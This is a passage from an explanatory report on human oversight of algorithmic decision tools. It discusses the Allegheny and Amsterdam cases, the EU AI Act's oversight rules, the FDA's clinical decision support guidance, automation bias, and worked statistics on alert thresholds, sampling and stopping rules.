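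But the Allegheny case also supports Green's second step. The workers corrected one case after another, apparently without any of them realising that the system was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Good case-by-case review can therefore hide a fault by preventing the disasters that would have drawn attention to it.

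Overrides can also introduce unfairness. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Kentucky judges overrode bail recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, which widened the racial gap in detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such effect with Allegheny's tool at the level they could measure.

Green would still allow both algorithms and human review, but he would first require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. The agency would need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Allegheny County could have produced such evidence before launch by giving its workers recorded calls with deliberately wrong scores.

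The proposal is demanding, because an agency can show an improvement only if it measures how well people decide without the algorithm. Without that evidence, the existing practice continues, even if it is worse. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, kept their role after the city dropped its model, despite their measured bias. Amsterdam also shows why he wants approval and not just consultation, since the city went ahead with its pilot more than a year after its advisory council had objected.

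### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission expects to make up 5% to 15% of those on the EU market, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The current text is available in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

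- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Biometric identification systems are the only high-risk systems for which Article 14 requires a second reviewer. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

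The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate must comply from 2 August 2028. A model like Amsterdam's would probably count as a stand-alone system.

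The Omnibus also changed organisations' duties to their staff. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission can limit the oversight duties for AI in regulated products where other safety laws give equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to say where this applies.

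#### Why automation bias is hard to regulate

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They find it odd that the Act names only this one, because reviewers are also prone to others, such as confirmation bias and the tendency to reject good advice from a machine.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty falls on the wrong party. The provider must enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, and the deployer controls many of its causes. A software provider can change the screen and the manual but can't give a tired reviewer a smaller caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty wherever they control the causes, and that Article 26 can plausibly be read this way, although this isn't explicit in the Act.

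Providers may also do what is easiest and put a notice on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier think this would fall short, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. In the Pakistani trials, doctors trained in AI still followed wrong advice, so a notice seems even less adequate. A provider might instead protect itself by making the system express doubt about everything. Reviewers would then reject more good output, and those errors would harm the deployer and the people it serves.

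Enforcement will be difficult too. A court usually examines one decision, and one wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without AI. Proving it would normally require evidence from many decisions, ideally with a comparison group. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and logs. Timestamps could help, for example by showing that someone approved a 40-page file after 12 seconds.

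Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare a reviewer's decision with. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness limit of 80%. A reviewer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the reviewer to the provider's limit. If the reviewer accepts the output, it is hard to say whether that was automation bias or a legitimate judgement.

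### The FDA's guidance on clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in January 2026 on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. The official page is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) has a transcript. The guidance, which is not binding, interprets a law that exempts software from device regulation if it meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, it works with ordinary medical information, it supports a professional's decision without directing it, and it lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation.

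Human review is therefore part of the American law's reason for leaving software outside device regulation, whereas the AI Act makes it an extra duty for risky systems. Green's concern about false security applies directly to the American exemption, because it depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, and a doctor who could review the basis of a recommendation may never do so.

The FDA limits this danger by denying the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, because automation bias, according to its guidance, gets worse when people have no time to consider other information. An alarm that detects sepsis is therefore a device, as is software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and warns of deterioration. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape regulation, but it becomes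 a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

The FDA recommends that developers seeking the exemption plainly describe the software's method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data in the patient's case. This is sensible given Allegheny, where false zeros caused the wrong scores, but software can flag a zero as suspicious only if its developers anticipated the problem.

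Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is time-critical. The term evidently covers a window of 24 hours but not a year, so a hospital that buys software to predict readmission within a week has to guess whether it applies.

Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer, a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The AI Act requires oversight "commensurate with the risks", and the FDA says developers may in some cases need to test usability. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the resulting problem of how to check compliance. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the AI Act to refer to current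 research on automation bias. That would help, but a standard can't set the workload for an office its drafters have never examined, so institutions will have to work out most of the numbers themselves.

### Matching alerts to staff

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 files a month, 1% of them faulty, and its staff can review 400. It can choose between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
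|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1.5% |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 100 |
| False alerts | 990 | 297 |
| Total alerts | 1,150 | 397 |
| Faulty files without an alert | 40 | 100 |
| Precision | 13.9% | 25.2% |

The lower threshold is more sensitive, but the staff can't review all 1,150 files it flags. If they review 400 of them in no particular order, they will find about 56 faulty ones. With the higher threshold, they can review every alert and find 100, assuming they recognise each fault. Reviewing the 400 highest-scoring files on the long list would work equally well. The gain comes from using the ranking to choose which files to review, and a shorter list ensures that staff do this.

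A manager might instead ask staff to check all 1,150 files, spending about a third of the usual time on each. This would find more than 100 faulty files only if the hurried reviewers still recognised over 62.5% of the faults, which the agency could test with a short trial. The agency could also hire more people to do the 750 or so extra reviews. These would find 60 more faulty files, or one for every 12 or 13 reviews. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much a faulty file costs.

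The evidence for limiting alerts is suggestive. One study in the review of shared decision support found that doctors paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them, but this may be because complicated patients trigger more alerts that doctors are right to override. Limited staff time is still a reason to limit alerts, since an alert can't help if nobody has time to open it.

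The higher threshold leaves 100 faulty files a month without an alert, half of all faulty files. The agency should state this openly, because otherwise managers and auditors may assume that somebody has cleared every file without an alert.

#### Checking files without alerts

The agency can review a random sample of files without alerts to see what the system misses. The higher threshold leaves 19,603 such files, of which 0.5% are faulty. A sample of 200 will contain one faulty file on average, and more than a third of the time it will contain none. By the rule of three, a sample with no faulty files is still consistent with up to about 290 missed files, though a manager might conclude from it that the system misses nothing.

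A useful estimate needs a far larger sample. About 3,000 files would yield some 15 faulty ones, and the true number of misses could still be around 50% higher or lower. Checking that many would take the team's entire capacity for more than seven months. The agency can spread the work by checking 200 files a month for 15 months, provided that neither the system nor the files change much in that time.

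An institution can learn faster by sampling some files more heavily than others. If the two thresholds in the example apply to the same score, the place to look is between them, where 60 of the 753 files are faulty. A sample of 200 from this band would find about 16 faults, enough to show whether a lower threshold would be worthwhile. The other 40 missed files are scattered among 18,850 with low scores, where a sample of 200 would usually find none. Those 40 may be the most worrying, because they include any kind of fault that the system has never learned to recognise.

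To find out whether the alerts do any good, the agency needs a comparison without them, which random checks can't provide. Hospitals can introduce alerts ward by ward in random order, as in the SCREEN trial. If an agency's files can wait, it is easier to hide a random tenth of the alerts for a month, see whether staff find those faults anyway, and then review the files. Ansari and colleagues' objection to withholding alerts is strongest where a delay can injure someone, so hospitals should make this comparison before staff come to depend on the system.

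### Helping reviewers notice errors

Reviewers need the two original passages to check a contradiction, and the underlying records to check a risk score. The Allegheny workers had such records. The laboratory tests of explanations give little reason to think that a list of the model's own weights is an adequate substitute. Original records take time to read, so reviewers need more time per case when they have more evidence to check.

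An agency can also have staff judge a case before they see the system's answer. In experiments, this reduced over-reliance on the system but could make people cling to a wrong first answer. It is most useful where people are at least as good as the system and the cases are few. The British Department for Work and Pensions goes further and hides the score from its reviewers, but this means they can't use a very high score as a reason to look harder. The department's published figures don't show whether hiding the score does more good than harm.

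Planted test cases measure how well reviewers work. The agency could mix 20 files with known answers into the 400 monthly reviews, including some alerts that give a plausible but wrong reason. If a reviewer gets 16 right, their true accuracy could be from about 56% to 94%, so one month's results are not enough to judge an individual. Results for a whole team over a year would be much more reliable. Planted cases might also keep reviewers attentive by making errors less rare, but the evidence for this comes from laboratory search tasks and may not apply to caseworkers reviewing files. On a hospital ward, a fake emergency alert would take a nurse away from real patients, so such tests belong in simulations.

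The trials of hospital alerts suggest that it also matters whether an alert reaches someone who can act on it. A reviewer who spots an error but needs three signatures to override the system has less authority than the procedure suggests. In Allegheny, workers needed only a supervisor's approval, and they overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels.

### Switching a system off and correcting its decisions

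Article 14 requires a way to stop a system but not a rule for when to stop it. Without such a rule, stopping depends on someone being willing to admit failure after the institution has spent money on the system and reorganised its work around it. Robodebt, for example, ran for four years despite the tribunal's rulings.

In the staffing example, the agency expects about 100 confirmed faults a month, and chance alone will almost never push the number below 75. The agency could therefore decide in advance to pause the system and investigate whenever the count falls below 75. Because a drop may have a harmless cause, such as fewer faulty files, or a human one, such as tired reviewers, the agency should investigate before retiring the system. Such a rule can be reasonable without a trial to prove that it works, but a badly chosen limit could lead the agency to pause a system that is preventing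 harm, and institutions need a plan for doing the work without it.

The people affected can supply information that no reviewer has. A claimant knows whether she worked in March, even if an employer's typing error has put the wrong answer in two databases. To use this knowledge, she has to learn that an alert played a part in the decision, see the records behind it and have a person reconsider the case before she has to pay. Michigan's claimants often could do none of these things. The harm they suffered is good evidence that a lack of appeal rights is dangerous, though it can't show how many errors a well-run appeal process would catch.

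Appeals also give a distorted picture of a system's errors. People with little money, time or command of the language may not appeal, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence of accuracy. People the system wrongly clears rarely complain, and a child in danger can't appeal when a hotline wrongly closes the case. Institutions therefore need to check a random sample of cleared and closed cases to find these errors.

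Robodebt's tribunal and Allegheny's hotline workers both corrected individual cases without fixing the system that kept producing the errors. An institution can address this by recording the reason for every override and successful appeal, and by having someone check those records for patterns each month. Fifty overrides that all mention missing income data would point to a broken database much faster than 50 separate corrections. The records have to be complete enough to use, and in the two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of the overrides had no documented reason.
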